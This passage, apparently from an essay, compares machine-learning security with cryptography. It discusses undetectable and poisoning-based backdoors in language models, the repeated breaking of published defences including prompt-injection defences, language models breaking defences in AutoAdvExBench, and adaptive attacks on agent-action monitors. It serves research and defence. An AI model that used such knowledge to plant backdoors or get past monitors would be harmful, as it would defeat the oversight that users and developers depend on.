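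This result covers every classifier if the tester can only send inputs and read outputs, but only certain simple networks if the tester can read the weights. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes extending the second case to modern deep networks as the big open question, since training adjusts all of their weights and might remove the backdoor. The theorem concerns deliberate sabotage and doesn't show that honest training produces undetectable flaws, although it does rule out a universal test that would find them.

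*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* rules out this kind of protection for backdoors planted only through the labels of poisoned training data. An attacker could still use other routes, such as the random choices made during training or direct changes to the weights. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a backdoor with an easily learned secret rule became easier to reconstruct as it became more effective. When the rule was cryptographically hard to learn, the attacker could not install the backdoor, nor could the defender reconstruct it.

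A client may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser's co-author Or Zamir compares this to hand sanitizer, which people can use without knowing whether their hands are dirty. For example, the client can supply the random numbers for training and demand a proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. Cryptographers similarly ask designers to derive a cipher's constants from a public rule, which leaves less room to hide a weakness. The proof adds considerable work, and the method doesn't help a client who relies on the trainer to choose the procedure.

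The client can also add random noise to each input, which can disrupt the small change that activates the backdoor. But the client has to know roughly how large the change is, and a trainer who expects the noise can design the backdoor to withstand it. Further training by the client may not help either, because Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors that survive it.

### The record of published defences

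Without a proof, confidence in a defence has to come from failed attempts to break it. The record for machine learning is poor. Carlini's 2019 lecture covers 13 defences from a leading 2018 conference. Seven were broken, two were correct, and four were outside the scope of the review. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), the 13 defences that researchers broke in 2020 had already been tested against adaptive attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a larger review, also from 2020, in which Croce and Hein tested more than 50 defended models. In most cases, the original evaluations had overstated robustness by more than 10 percentage points.

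Defences for language models have done no better. *Beyond Pattern Matching* reports that in 2025 Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tested against instructions planted in documents, with attack success rates above 50%. In October of that year, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, most with success rates above 90%, although the rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. *AutoDojo* tested ten more in June 2026 and found that many were either insecure or made the AI agent much less useful. In November 2026, *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* reported that another type of defence fails.

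AI systems can now do some of the work of breaking defences. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) had language models attack published defences for image classifiers. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the defences written as exercises and 30% of those in researchers' original code.

These counts are not a random sample, since researchers tend to choose defences they think they can break. Some approaches have also lasted. Carlini's lecture lists adversarial training among the effective defences, and randomized smoothing has a proven guarantee that no better attack can break.

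In a 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini said that AES was "basically perfect" within six years, while researchers who had studied adversarial examples for longer were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break. The best published key-recovery attack on full AES-128, from 2011, is only about four times faster than trying every key.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards cryptography, because AES won a competition. The US government received 15 candidates in 1998, and cryptanalysts soon found serious weaknesses in several of them. Most proposed ciphers have probably been weak. Still, a few cryptographic designs have survived decades of attack, and machine learning does not yet have a comparable safeguard for general behaviour.

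### A young field or the wrong kind of theory

Carlini's comparison of machine learning security to cryptography before Shannon gives some reason for hope, since cryptography eventually matured. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, another of Goldwasser's co-authors, told Quanta Magazine that the field reminded him of cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s, when people built working systems without a comprehensive theory. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, Schneier instead compares it to cryptography in the 1990s, when attacks came easily and new ciphers were often broken soon after publication. He expects the science to settle down as it did then, though he also calls machine learning "a sloppy misunderstood mess" and far less mathematically sound than cryptography.

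On this view, the lack of success so far is unsurprising. Thirty-five years passed between Shannon's paper on secrecy and the journal version of Goldwasser and Micali's definition. Researchers have studied adversarial examples in neural networks only since 2013.

Other people doubt that this kind of theory can explain much about deep learning. In a 2022 debate among AI safety researchers, some sceptics pointed to computer vision, which researchers treated as applied mathematics for much of the 1980s and 1990s. Networks trained on large datasets later overtook most of that work. New theories of why neural networks generalise appear every year, but none has settled the question. The sceptics also argued that security engineers rarely look for airtight guarantees and instead make attacks steadily harder to carry out. Daniel Kunin, who works on a theory of deep learning, agrees in Imbue's *learning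 mechanics* that trial and error has driven most of the field's progress, but thinks a theory would have practical and safety benefits.

Critics in the 2022 debate replied that cryptography had greatly improved computer security by aiming for rigorous guarantees under stated assumptions. They also argued that theory-led methods lost in computer vision because trained networks were more capable, which is weak evidence about whether those networks are safer. Safety, they added, might require giving up some capability. VaultGemma, which gave up capability for a proof of privacy, supports this point.

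The analogy with early cryptography is limited because cryptographers choose the functions they use and can discard any that are too hard to analyse or too easy to break, whereas developers of general-purpose models have to deal with language and images as they are. More time may not remove this difference. If nothing about handling language and images is hard for an attacker, better definitions will clarify the problem but won't make it solvable.

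The record of broken defences fits both views, because ciphers also fell regularly before cryptography matured. The optimists would have stronger evidence if researchers found a natural task in which efficient attackers fail although adversarial examples exist, or a setting that doubles the measured effort of an attack each time the developer adds a small, fixed amount of work. They would also have stronger evidence if a published safeguard withstood years of well-funded attacks by people who knew its design. Steady progress on defending against small changes to images would also help. Rando and colleagues argue that if researchers cannot solve carefully defined problems like this, they have little hope of solving the vaguer problems of language models, and they warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress. The sceptics' case will grow stronger if AI attackers keep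 breaking new defences with less and less effort while proofs remain confined to artificial tasks and added components.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* sets out a protocol for attacking monitors that approve or block an AI agent's actions according to fixed rules. The attacker knows the rules and optimises against them. The monitors will be a real advance on earlier defences if they stop nearly every attack, but if they fail as those did, the field will have repeated its mistake. In June 2026 the test was under way and its result was not known. Because the monitors are ordinary programs, success would show that engineers can restrict what an agent does, but not whether anyone can secure the behaviour of the model inside it.
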